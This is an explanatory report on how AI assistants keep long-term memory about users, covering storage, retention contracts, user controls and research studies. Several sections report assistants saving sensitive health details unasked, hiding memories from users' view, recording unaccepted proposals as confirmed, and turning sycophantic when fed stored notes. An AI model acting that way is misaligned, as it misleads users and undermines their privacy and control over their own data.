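# Who governs the long-term memory that AI providers keep about users and organisations

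## What is persistent AI state, and who holds it?

Persistent state is information that an AI system keeps after a session ends and can use in later ones. A chat assistant may keep a note that its user is vegetarian. A coding agent, which uses a language model and other software to work through a task in many steps, may keep a list of the fixes it has tried. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all now have some form of persistent state.

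In most AI products with long-term memory, the company that supplies the model (the provider) also runs the memory store, a database or set of files that holds the information separately from the model. Over months, the store can build up a fairly detailed record of a person's life or an organisation's work. Somebody has to decide what goes into the record, and who may read, correct, delete, move or demand it. This is hard to settle partly because the word "memory" covers several things that work quite differently.

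### Three things that share one name

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, separates parametric, contextual and external memory. Parametric memory is what training left in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output for a given input. It is in effect a lossy compression of the training text, and it stays fixed while people use the model. Contextual memory is the text the model works on for one reply, including the instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the software has fetched. External memory is whatever the product saves elsewhere and can feed back to the model later, such as logs, user profiles and document indexes. The persistent state that a provider hosts is external memory.

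The model itself carries little forward between messages, even though a chat feels continuous. The application typically sends it the earlier messages, or a summary of them, along with each new one. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, a piece for the law firm ZwillGen, describe this as "the model being handed its notes again and again". Long-term memory works the same way, using notes from earlier conversations. Loomba and Leong add that saved information usually sits in storage that the company can search, whereas the contents of a trained model are far harder to inspect. Legally, saved information may therefore look much like an ordinary database of personal information, with the familiar duties of access, correction and deletion.

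A language model's weights don't retain information from chats, but the product built around the model can. Many people wrongly believe either that an assistant learns from every chat or that it retains nothing because language models are stateless. Lin suggests asking instead where a product stores a piece of information, how it reuses it, and under what policy.

The layers are separate, but a provider can train a later model on stored chats. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models when a particular setting is on, according to its help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. By default it does not do this with business workspaces or, since March 2023, with data that customers send through its developer interface, according to its developer documentation. A remark can therefore pass from the store into a future model's weights, but only through a separate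 training run, and deleting the stored copy afterwards would not change those weights.

### The life of a stored memory

If a user mentions that they will be in Singapore in July, the system has to extract that remark before it can use it in a later chat. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, the original ChatGPT memory of April 2024 extracted such details during the conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an explicit request to remember. A year later, OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes through past chats and compiles what seems useful. The 2026 version of memory is based on that process. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that extraction may happen at each turn of a conversation, as in ChatGPT, or at the end of a session, as in Claude.

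The change matters for user control. A saved memory is a discrete item about the user. Someone who types "remember this" knows that one exists, though the system may also write saved memories on its own initiative. Derived memory is a summary, profile, inference or similar product that a background process makes from chats, files or connected apps, and no single event alerts the user that it has been created.

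Next the system writes a record. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting state, says a complete record would include its content, what authorises the system to act on it, which users and tools it is for, whether anyone may revise it, where it came from, which decisions it has influenced, its type (such as evidence, a preference or a commitment to act) and its date. Most memory systems represent only the content explicitly. Ding and colleagues would also quarantine each new record until a check had cleared its source and authority. Of the works they surveyed, 200 deal with writing records and 87 with validating them. These counts suggest where research effort has gone, but they don't show what ChatGPT or Claude does internally.

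The record then goes into fairly ordinary storage, whether text files, a conventional database or a vector database. A vector database holds embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place passages of similar meaning close together. Software can use them to find a relevant note even when the user's new message shares no words with it.

A stored note about a user's plans can go out of date. OpenAI gives the example of a user back home in California who asks for take-out that is still open. Working from an old note about a trip, the assistant reports that it is about 5:19 on a Sunday morning in Singapore and suggests places there. The newer system is meant to rewrite "You're going to Singapore in July" as "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Automatic revision can also introduce errors. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who likes sponge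 cake. Although the user has said nothing false, a system that updates too readily infers that the allergy is gone, saves that, and uses it in later recommendations.

Retrieval is the last step before a stored note is used. Some systems load every note at the start of each conversation, while others select only some. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT looks for relevant context only when it is likely to improve the response, and may use that context in web searches as well as in its answer. A request for dinner ideas can therefore bring back the gluten note even if the request doesn't mention gluten.

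### How a note changes the answer without changing the model

Pulipaka and colleagues give the insertion step a simple formal description. The store for a user $u$ is a set of text statements:

$$\mathcal{M}_u = \{m_1, \dots, m_n\}$$

When the user sends a query $q$, the software places these statements in front of it to form the prompt $p$, where $\parallel$ means joining two pieces of text:

$$p = [\mathcal{M}_u \parallel q]$$

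The model then produces an answer $y$:

$$y \sim f_\theta(\cdot \mid p)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model and $\theta$ its weights. For any prompt, the weights determine how likely each possible answer is, and the system samples one.

The parameters $\theta$ have no subscript $u$ because they are the same for every user. Two users can still send the same $q$ to the same model and get systematically different answers, because $\mathcal{M}_u$ differs and the model receives a different $p$. In a demonstration from OpenAI's announcement, a user asks what to buy for automatic flash metering in underwater photography. Without memory, the model gives a generic checklist and a warning to match camera, housing and flash. With memory, and without any retraining, it names the user's Sony camera and housing and recommends a specific flash trigger.

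This is the simplest case, where the whole store goes into the prompt. A system that retrieves selectively would include only a subset of $\mathcal{M}_u$ chosen to suit $q$. Pulipaka and colleagues also leave out agents that use tools, where a note could change what the agent does as well as what it says. In both cases, stored memory still affects the output, so anyone who can write to $\mathcal{M}_u$ can influence what the user hears without changing the model's weights. A company that tests an assistant with an empty store tests it on $q$ alone, and the results may poorly predict its answers for someone with two years of notes. On test cases built to provoke the problem, memories from an unrelated domain distorted answers at a median rate of 53% across 18 models.

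Removing $m_3$ from $\mathcal{M}_u$ keeps that record out of the next prompt, but the same fact may still reach $p$ by another route. OpenAI stores saved memories separately from chat history, so deleting a chat does not automatically delete a memory saved from it, and deleting the memory leaves the chat in place. The company may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Ding and colleagues see the same pattern in memory systems generally, where a deletion edits the primary store but summaries and embeddings retain the content. Ways to trace and undo what an agent did because of a bad record are rarer still, and only 27 of the 435 works touch on such a rollback.

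### What ends up in the store

Persistent AI state ranges from a user's exact words to material that no user wrote. Transcripts and uploaded files keep the original content. Saved memories usually rephrase what the user said, and summaries and profiles may contain conclusions the user never stated. Embeddings are hardly readable, but they derive from the text, so a deletion that misses them is incomplete. Depending on plan and region, ChatGPT's memory can draw on files in the user's library and connected apps such as Gmail as well as the user's chats, so it can also draw on emails that other people wrote.

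Agents also keep task state: the goal, the finished and outstanding steps, and what each tool returned. Ding and colleagues count permissions, access credentials and triggers (the conditions under which an agent should act unprompted) as persistent state too. An access token outlasts the session and helps determine what the agent can do next, so a definition that excluded it because few people would call it a memory would miss some of the most consequential items.

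Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, treats activity logs as a separate kind of memory in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). It distinguishes the working memory an agent uses to do its job from the records people use to manage the system, such as logs of each component and of the outside services it has called. Working memory may last for one run or across many, and the long-term part includes facts about the user, past events and rules for performing tasks. An organisation can keep all of it in one large repository or divide it by purpose, case and user so that, for example, a password given for one job can't be accessed in another.

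The AEPD calls the logs "shadow memory". It says they make it possible to trace what an agent did and investigate incidents, but can also turn into close surveillance of staff or a source of data for other purposes, such as adjusting a model. It singles out the case where one language model serves several processes in an organisation. The model's logs then collect the prompts from all of them, which puts information the organisation had meant to keep apart in one place. The risk grows when an outside company runs the model.

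OpenAI's developer documentation similarly separates "application state", which a feature needs to work, from logs for monitoring abuse. OpenAI keeps abuse logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs them to prevent harm. That limit doesn't cover application state for stored conversations, agents and vector databases, which OpenAI keeps until the customer deletes it.

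### The parties

Four parties recur in any dispute over this material. The user is the person who types or speaks to the system. The deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, for its staff, customers or the public. The provider supplies the model or assistant and often hosts the store. The data subject is the person the personal data are about, who need not be the user. Loomba and Leong's sponge-cake enthusiast becomes a data subject as soon as the system saves a note that identifies him, even if he has never opened the application.

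European data protection law, chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), defines two roles that do not map directly onto this list. A controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles that data on the controller's behalf and instructions. A provider's role depends on the product and on what the provider does with the data, so it cannot be determined from server ownership alone.

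### Four ways to host the store

Possession of the store is a separate matter from control over it, and common arrangements combine the two differently.

| Arrangement | Who holds the store | Who mainly decides how long it lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer assistant | Provider | The user, within the provider's settings | Personal ChatGPT account |
| Enterprise workspace | Provider | Usually the customer's administrators | ChatGPT Enterprise |
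| Developer interface with provider-side state | Provider, or a cloud company | The customer's developers | OpenAI conversations, Claude Managed Agents |
| Customer-run store | Customer | The customer | Claude's memory tool |

In a consumer assistant, the provider designs the whole memory process, from what the system extracts to what the settings page displays, and the user can use only the controls provided. A workspace adds an employer between the provider and the user. OpenAI lets ChatGPT Enterprise administrators control how long it retains content, while on the ChatGPT Team plan each end user decides whether to keep their own conversations. The label "incognito" can mislead users, because an incognito chat in Claude adds nothing to memory but, according to Anthropic, is still subject to the standard retention settings on Team and Enterprise plans.

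Developers' software sends requests to the models through an interface (an API). A plain request may leave little behind, but many convenient features store something. OpenAI's Responses API keeps response data for at least 30 days unless the customer turns storage off, and objects from its older Assistants API stay indefinitely unless someone deletes them. Anthropic's Managed Agents service keeps session transcripts until the customer deletes them, and now has built-in memory in public beta. Customers use built-in memory to avoid the work of running their own store. One early customer, quoted in Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, said it "lets us stop building memory infra and focus on the product itself".

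The company that holds the data is not always the one that built the model. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, on Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company is the data processor, and retained data stay in its environment.

With Claude's memory tool, Anthropic supplies the model's behaviour and the customer owns the memory files. The model sends a request to read or write a file under a directory named /memories. The customer's application carries out the request on storage the customer chooses and returns the result. The customer can inspect the files, back them up, or give each user a separate directory.

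The formula from PersistBench still applies when the customer runs the store. Whatever the application retrieves from that store has to go into $p$, and $p$ goes to whoever runs the model. The customer keeps the memory between requests, but the provider receives the retrieved contents at the moment of use, and whether it keeps a copy depends on its logs.

### Why agents sit badly with zero data retention

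Businesses with sensitive data have often dealt with that last worry by contract. Under a zero data retention agreement, the provider does not keep inputs and outputs after handling a request. This suits self-contained tasks, such as translating a document or classifying an email.

In an agent's work, by contrast, each step uses the results of earlier ones, and to recover from a failed step, the agent needs a record of what it has already tried. *Stateful AI*, a post on the law firm Pillsbury's Internet and Technology Law blog, adds that an agent may have to hold a user's intent for minutes or hours while it waits for a person to approve something. Suppose an agent on a task lasting several days has paid one supplier and is waiting for permission to pay the next. If it restarts without a record of the first payment, it may pay that supplier again.

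Providers' zero-retention terms exclude features that store data. Mistral's *Zero data retention* excludes agents, conversations, document libraries and files because such services "must store data to work". OpenAI marks its conversations, agents and vector stores as ineligible. An earlier version of Anthropic's *API and data retention* explained that ineligible features "are typically stateful" and warned that the API does not block them for customers with a zero-retention arrangement. A developer at such a company can therefore create a lasting store on the provider's servers by calling one of these features, and the contract will not prevent it.

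Pillsbury's lawyers conclude that zero data retention will become "less operationally plausible". That is probably right about ready-made agent services, but their argument shows only that an agent needs state, not that the provider must hold it. Anthropic's memory tool is compatible with zero retention, and so are Managed Agents that customers host themselves, because the customer stores the transcripts. The provider can also condense a long session into a shorter text and return it to the customer, who sends it back with the next request. All of these options leave the customer with more to build and secure.

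However, customer-held working memory does not address a newer demand to retain data for safety monitoring. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) argues that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, such as an agent carrying on after someone has told it to stop. Anthropic went further and announced 30-day retention for its most capable models. It expected the decision to be unpopular but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

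OpenAI's alternative, Private Safety Processing, leaves the content on the customer's infrastructure or encrypts it with the customer's keys, and automated systems send OpenAI only a limited warning signal. Anthropic has since introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which the safety data go to the customer's storage, for eligible organisations. Without that arrangement or special authorisation from Anthropic, a company that keeps all its agent's memory files in-house but calls Claude Fable 5.2 directly will still have its prompts stored on Anthropic's servers for 30 days.

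## What do assistants store about people, and how does it affect their answers?

Providers don't publish the contents of their memory stores, so much of what outsiders know comes from users who requested their own files and passed them to researchers. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) draws on data that 80 ChatGPT users obtained through the GDPR's right of access and shared. The participants came from Prolific, a site that recruits people for studies, and all had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. About a third lived in the United States and most of the rest in Europe.

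ChatGPT saves a memory by calling an internal tool named "bio", and each call leaves a trace in the exported file. The researchers matched each trace to the user message just before it. They found 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the 80 people, or roughly one for every eleven messages in the conversations concerned.

### Who decides what to save

Users had asked for only 84 of the entries (4%), and ChatGPT created the rest without being asked. To tell the two apart, the researchers searched users' messages for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory". This test is rough and may have missed some requests, because the phrases they give are all English, while 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages.

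A larger study suggests it didn't miss many. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined 7,051 entries from 766 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Their list of phrases also covered Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu and allowed for misspellings, and they still classed 95% of entries as automatic. Because two such different samples agree, the figure is probably about right for this version of ChatGPT's memory.

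It doesn't show that users objected, or even that they were unaware. OpenAI's help page *Your Year with ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT notifies users when it saves or updates a memory. But when Zaman and Hoque tried this, the notification did not always appear.

### What the notes contain

Dash and colleagues gave GPT-4o the GDPR's definitions and had it label each entry. It found personal data in 28% of entries and what the GDPR calls special-category data, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation, in 7%. These labels are somewhat unreliable, since GPT-4o agreed with the researchers' own coding only 74% of the time on a sample of 100. The 28% is also probably too low as a legal estimate, because the GDPR's definition covers any information relating to an identifiable person, and every entry is in somebody's account.

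Of the people with memories, 91% had at least one entry containing personal data, 54% had at least one with special-category data, and 35% had at least one about their health. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asks. But about 143 entries held special-category data, and users had requested only 84 entries of any kind. If the labels are roughly right, ChatGPT saved at least about 60 sensitive entries without being asked.

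It is harder to say how common health notes are. The model Zaman and Hoque used put 41% of their entries in a health category, but it scored 82% of all entries as carrying no health privacy risk, which leaves only 18%. It also had instructions to treat any symptom as the user's own unless the user said otherwise. Individual notes are perhaps more informative than the totals. One, with identifying details changed, begins "User experiences a persistent dry cough", which may well be out of date within weeks.

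The most quoted finding of Dash and colleagues is that 52% of ChatGPT's memory entries contain psychological insights. They borrowed seven categories from research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and feel, and used GPT-4o to check each entry against them. It agreed with the human coders 93% of the time. The categories are broad, so an entry can count as psychological just because it records a preference or goal, which is classed as a desire. Of the psychological entries, 73% recorded a desire, 14% an emotion and 11% a belief. Some entries are still intimate, such as one recording that the user has felt lonely at times despite having friends and family.

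### How closely the notes follow what people said

The fourth headline figure, that 84% of memories are directly grounded in what the user said, is easy to misread as an accuracy rate. It is an average word overlap. For a memory $m$ and a comparison text $C$, the score is:

$$g(m, C) = \frac{\text{words of } m \text{ that also occur in } C}{\text{words of } m}$$

Suppose a user writes "My father can't take ibuprofen" and the system saves "The user can't take ibuprofen". Three of the note's five words appear in the message, so $g$ is 60%, even though the note is about the wrong person.

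The overlap also depends on what $C$ includes. It averaged 47% when $C$ was only the message that triggered the note, and 63% when $C$ also included the user's earlier messages from the same conversation. It reached 84% only when the researchers also added memories that ChatGPT had already saved, which are in ChatGPT's words. Many notes begin with "User" or "The user", and those words would match earlier notes whatever the rest of the note contained.

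In a separate, more useful check, GPT-4o compared each memory with the user's history and rated how well the history supported it. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased and 14% as logically inferred. The remaining 9% had weak support or none. That is about 185 entries, or nearly three for each person with memories. Some of these may be correct, because the facts came from uploaded files that GPT-4o was not given. In other cases, ChatGPT inferred too much. For example, when one user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", it saved "User likes Nirvana."

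### Rewording a message before sending it

Dash and colleagues also propose a tool, Attribution Shield, that checks messages before ChatGPT receives them. An open model predicts what ChatGPT would save, warns the user if that information is sensitive, and suggests a less personal wording. For example, it rewords "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" as "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

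The researchers adapted three open models using examples from only five users, then tested the rewording on about 36 messages. GPT-4o rated the new version less revealing in at least 94% of cases, and the human coders thought about nine in ten rewordings kept the message's usefulness. That is promising for such a small test, but the tool suits general questions best, because someone asking whether a drug is safe with their kidney disease has to mention the disease. The tool also does not change existing notes, and it leaves the work to the user.

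The researchers also ran the predictor on every message, including those from which ChatGPT had saved nothing, and the share of notes with personal data rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%. This gives a rough idea of what a system that processes all of a user's chats might collect.

### What the lists leave out

OpenAI now uses such a system, a continuously updated summary, as ChatGPT's default. Both studies of donated files examined the older saved memories, so none of the four headline percentages describes this summary. Zaman and Hoque report that, as far as they can tell, the exported file no longer contains the memory entries. If so, outside researchers can't simply repeat these studies on the newer system.

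Researchers can still test what assistants remember by questioning them directly. For *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) invented two people with about 83 personal details each and had them chat with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika without asking for anything to be remembered. The researchers then deleted the chats, left the persistent memory in place, and asked about every detail. They also checked the memory page, where there was one. Counting details found by any method, ChatGPT had kept 81% and Claude 31%.

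Asking the assistants about each detail recovered on average 21 percentage points more of the details than their memory pages displayed. The gap was 31 points for ChatGPT, and Gemini and Copilot displayed none of the details. Claude had no gap, so hidden memory seems avoidable. The sample was small, with two invented people on free accounts, and a correct answer shows only that the detail is still stored somewhere, possibly in a deleted chat that had not yet been fully erased.

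ChatGPT's newer summary page isn't a complete list either. According to a reply in the OpenAI forum thread *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?*, the company's FAQ describes the summary as a high-level synthesis that may omit some memories.

### What users think is in there

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China about ChatGPT's memory for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, fetches stored text and adds it to the prompt.) The interviews covered set topics but left room for follow-up questions, and two researchers coded the transcripts by theme.

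Participants held four views of how memory works. Some thought it lasted only for one conversation. Others believed that their chats went straight into the model's training data. A third group described a system that summarises what users say and picks out points to keep, which is fairly close to the truth. The rest, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature, said they didn't know. People who hold the first view may well disclose more than they would if they knew the system would keep what they said.

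Several participants complained of memories that were wrong or used in the wrong context. One had asked about combustion, his research field, and the assistant then brought it up in answers about unrelated coursework. Participants wanted to approve memories before the system saved them, edit and sort them, set some to expire, and choose which ones applied to a given task. They also wanted to see which memory had affected an answer. They particularly disliked the system making inferences about them, which one participant compared to "running naked". They wanted to know what the system had inferred and how confident it was, and to be able to delete the inference.

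The participants were 19 to 27 years old and mostly highly educated, so the study can show the range of views but not how common each one is. Zhang and colleagues also noticed that people confused long-term memory with the context of a single chat, so some of the complaints may be about that context.

### How stored notes change unrelated answers

Accurate notes can also cause problems. PersistBench, the source of the 53% median leakage rate cited earlier, tests for two of them. In cross-domain leakage, a note from one part of the user's life distorts an answer about another. In memory-induced sycophancy, a note about the user's beliefs or identity leads the model to agree with the user when the question calls for a neutral answer.

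Pulipaka and colleagues wrote 200 test cases for each problem, plus 100 in which a good answer needs the stored notes. Each case pairs a question with between 4 and 16 invented notes. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro generate candidates, and a search procedure favoured those that made a set of trial models fail. People then reviewed the survivors for realism. Each of the 18 models under test answered every leakage and sycophancy case three times, another model graded the answers, and one bad answer in three counted as a failure. The results for six of the models, in per cent, show how much that last rule matters:

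| Model | Leakage, one answer | Leakage, any of three | Sycophancy, one answer | Sycophancy, any of three | Failed to use helpful notes fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5 | 4 | 36 | 59 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 18 | 76 | 87.5 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 13 | 69.5 | 88 | 53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.5 | 59.5 | 95.5 | 100 | 4 |
| Grok 4 | 55 | 86 | 99 | 100 | 5 |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 76 | 91 | 96 | 100 | 12 |

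Across all 18 models, the median sycophancy rate was 98%. The worst leakage came from notes about education and upbringing, which distorted 61% of answers to health questions.

The notes seem to be the main cause of these failures. When the researchers gave five of the models the sycophancy questions without notes, the failure rate fell to about 30%. The grader still had the notes in that test, so 30% may be a little high. It is much less clear how often the failures happen in ordinary use. Pulipaka and colleagues argue that their sycophancy cases approximate the real risk. That seems too strong, because the search favoured cases that made models fail. The grader was also strict on leakage. A person who checked a sample found that about a third of the answers it had failed were acceptable.

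Giving the model fewer notes reduces some problems but worsens another. A filter that passed on only notes closely matching the question cut average sycophancy from 88% to 14% and leakage from 50% to zero, but it raised failures on questions that needed a stored note from 20% to 97%.

Later tests, which included some newer models, produced similar results. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared models given the earlier chat itself with models given notes from three separate memory systems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave sycophantic answers 1.6% of the time with the chat history alone and 40.2% with notes from Mem0, one of the three systems. Kimi K2.5 reached 69.8% with Mem0 on moral questions. GPT-5.2's rate on science questions rose much less, from 1.1% to at most 3.7%. The same conversation can therefore make a model more sycophantic as notes than in full, perhaps because the notes omit context that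 would help the model discount it. None of the three systems is the one used in ChatGPT or Claude, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

*OP-Bench* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Memory systems in its tests fetched notes even when none was relevant, and the models then gave those notes too much weight and took a more approving tone. In *Beyond Similarity* (2026), truthful notes from ordinary use also influenced the settings agents chose when calling other software.

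### How a mistake reaches later answers

True notes can distort an answer, false ones can do worse, and an assistant can create false notes even when the user makes no mistake. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined how two agents stored proposals that the user had never accepted. When the agents kept such a proposal, they recorded it as confirmed information 86% to 100% of the time.

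Repeated rewriting adds further errors. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) followed notes through several rounds of extraction and consolidation. With a Gemma model, its two measures of distortion rose from 8% and 16% after the first extraction to 70% and 78% by the fourth round. When the researchers replaced a correct note with a distorted one, failures on the questions that followed rose by 84 to 93 percentage points. OpenAI's process may well do better. According to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*, the system scored 75.1% for accuracy over time in the company's internal tests, up from 52.2% in 2025. Even at that level, many of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users could have stale or wrong notes.

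Months after the assistant stores the note that wrongly says the user can't take ibuprofen, the user asks what to take for a sore back, and the assistant suggests only other painkillers. The answer seems sensible and doesn't mention the father, so the user has little reason to question it. The note stays in the store and can affect later answers too. ChatGPT now has a "memory sources" feature that lets users see what it used to personalise an answer, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, but it would help here only if the user thought to look.

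## What can users see, correct and delete?

Someone who suspects that ChatGPT has recorded their father's problem with ibuprofen as their own can check the memory settings. What they see depends on which version of memory their account has. OpenAI still offers the older list of saved memories alongside a newer, summary-based version called improved memory. Some users can switch between the two without affecting their chats.

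### ChatGPT's controls

A user with the list can delete notes one by one, in the settings or by telling ChatGPT to forget something. Depending on the plan and platform, they may also be able to search and sort the notes or look at earlier versions. A user with the improved memory feature gets a memory summary, which they can correct by typing into a text field or highlighting the passage that is wrong. Some accounts also offer "Don't mention this again", and a menu has the option "Delete and turn off memory".

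Some ChatGPT accounts have two further switches. "Reference saved memories" covers the notes, and "Reference chat history" covers what ChatGPT has picked up from past conversations. There is no separate storage limit for what it picks up this way. Turning off "Reference saved memories" also turns off "Reference chat history", but a user can turn off chat history alone. On a linked teenager's account, a parent or guardian can manage the supported settings.

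ChatGPT's temporary chats never create or update memories. Users decide before starting one whether it can use existing memories, and can't change that choice afterwards. Saving a temporary chat turns it into a regular one, and ChatGPT may then use it to personalise later answers. Locked chats give weaker protection. New messages in a locked chat don't personalise regular chats, but locking doesn't remove anything ChatGPT had already remembered, and permanently unlocking the chat can make the whole chat available to memory.

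### Deleting one diagnosis

Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT that she has just learned she has epilepsy, and asks it to remember. (In principle she has to ask, because OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to save health details unprompted.) She also uploads her neurologist's letter, which ChatGPT stores in her Library. Some time later, the memory summary mentions epilepsy. The diagnosis is now in a chat, a saved memory, the summary and a file. A year later, she uses ChatGPT mostly for work and wants the diagnosis gone. Her account has all the controls, though not every account does.

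She will probably start by deleting the chat, which removes the conversation but not the saved memory or the letter in the Library. OpenAI lists the summary as a separate place to clear, so deleting the chat may not remove the line about epilepsy. ChatGPT could still tailor an answer to her condition the next day.

If she deletes the saved memory but not the chat, ChatGPT stops using that memory. The chat and the letter remain, though, and ChatGPT can still get the diagnosis from either if her settings allow it. OpenAI may also keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

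"Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a user's epilepsy. It does not delete the underlying chat, file or email. The option might suit someone who is tired of hearing about their condition whenever they ask for holiday ideas, but it doesn't help someone who wants the record gone.

If she turns off chat-history reference, OpenAI schedules everything ChatGPT has remembered from past chats for deletion from its systems within 30 days. The original chats, the letter and the saved memory remain, and because she explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember the diagnosis, the saved memory is enough to keep it in use. She also loses whatever else ChatGPT had learned from her chats, including things she would have liked to keep.

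The last option, "Delete and turn off memory", deletes the remembered information shown in the summary and switches memory off. Past chats remain, and so does the letter, because clearing the Library is a separate step. If she later turns memory back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats still in her history, including memories of the diagnosis. OpenAI's wording leaves it unclear what happens to remembered details that the summary doesn't display. They shouldn't personalise her answers while memory is off, although OpenAI still makes limited use of context for safety.

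OpenAI should delete what ChatGPT learned from past chats within 30 days of her turning off that setting. It may also keep logs of a saved memory for up to 30 days after she deletes it. Neither limit applies to the original chat or the letter, which she has to delete herself.

To remove the diagnosis, she therefore has to delete the saved memory, take the line out of the summary, delete the letter, and delete the original chat and every later one that mentions epilepsy, including archived chats. The later chats are likely to be the tedious part, because each time ChatGPT brought up her condition, it put the diagnosis into another conversation. If Gmail is connected and her clinic has written to her, she has to deal with the emails too. Disconnecting Gmail stops future access but does not remove past chats that used the emails. OpenAI also warns that deletions can take time to have effect.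 She may also have a legal right to erasure, but she would have to ask the company for it rather than change a setting.

### How the other assistants compare

Users stop Gemini from personalising answers with what a chat contained by deleting that chat, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). In Claude, however, memories made from a deleted chat remain until the user deletes them too, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

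Under Claude's older memory system, which some Enterprise customers still have, deleting a conversation also removes it from the memory summary within 24 hours. A user who learned that rule and doesn't know it has changed could now delete a chat and wrongly believe that Claude had forgotten its contents.

These are the main controls for personal accounts, according to the companies' own documents. Meta's help pages on memory date from 2025, so its settings may have changed since.

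| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Meta AI | Microsoft Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default setting | Improved memory, where available | On, but sensitive topics off | On in some countries; Google relies on consent in the EU and UK | Saves relevant details automatically | Apparently on |
| Viewing | Summary or list of notes; sources under some answers | Everything in memory, by topic | Summary by category, with a history of changes | List of details | List of saved memories |
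| Editing | Correct the summary or a note | Edit a topic, or ask in a chat | Edit the summary, or ask | No editing tool described | No editing tool described |
| Deletion | Separate steps for notes, summary, chats and files | Single topics, or a full reset | Parts of the summary; whole chats | One or several details | One memory or all of them |
| Temporary chats | Yes, with or without existing memories | Yes ("incognito") | Yes, kept for 72 hours | None described | None described |
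| Retention after deletion | Logs of deleted notes for up to 30 days | No period given for memories | Chats seen by human reviewers for up to three years | No period given | No period given |

Claude's memory is the easiest to inspect. Anthropic's announcement of the current version, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, describes a list of short files, one for each topic, which the user can read, edit or delete. If a user replaces their company's old name in one file, Claude uses the new name in every later conversation.

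Claude also treats the epilepsy case differently, because by default it saves nothing about health, race, religious beliefs, politics or gender identity. The first time it doesn't save something for this reason, it shows a notice that lets the user allow sensitive topics. If the user allows them, a notice appears each time Claude saves a sensitive item, and turning the setting off again removes those already in memory. It never saves some things, such as government ID numbers, criminal history and immigration status, even on request.

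The woman with epilepsy would therefore have to opt in before Claude put her diagnosis into memory. But the chat would still exist. On paid plans, Claude can search past conversations when a user asks, so the diagnosis could come up again. This search feature has a separate switch, which is on by default.

Users who turn off Claude's memory must either pause or reset it. A reset permanently deletes every memory. A pause keeps them but stops Claude from using them or adding new ones, and conversations held during the pause stay out of memory even after the user turns it back on. This is safer than ChatGPT, where turning memory back on can draw in old chats. Users can also turn off Claude's memory for a single chat.

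Gemini's memory page was no help in the *FORGETMENOT* tests, but in November 2026 users got a better view of what Gemini remembers. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Gemini now sorts memories into categories such as relationships, work and interests, and that users can edit or remove details and check the history of changes. Google officially limits the feature to adults in the United States who pay for an AI plan and use English. Keverenge got it to work on a free account outside the country, but only in a browser.

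Gemini's defaults are less cautious than Claude's. When memory is on, Gemini may use sensitive information from chats to personalise answers, and Google suggests a temporary chat for anything a user doesn't want remembered. According to Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, a user who wants to clear everything has to separately turn off memory, delete their chats and turn off Keep Activity, the setting that saves chats to their Google account.

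Gemini's Keep Activity setting, which saves chats, is on by default for adults. Google deletes the saved chats after 18 months unless the user changes that to 3 months, 36 months or never. Anything the user has explicitly asked Gemini to save stays until they delete it.

Users cannot delete some copies of their chats. Human reviewers read some Gemini chats to improve Google's services and check for abuse. Google disconnects these chats from the user's account and keeps them for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. Disconnecting a chat makes its author harder to identify, but a chat that includes a neurologist's letter may well contain the patient's name.

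Meta AI displays "Memory updated" when it saves a detail, and tapping the notice opens the list of saved details. This is a good moment to catch a mistake, because the user still remembers what they said. Users can delete a detail in the settings or tell the assistant to forget it, but Meta warns that Meta AI may still mention it if it came up in a recent conversation. If a user has joined several accounts in Meta's Accounts Center, the assistant shares what it remembers across them.

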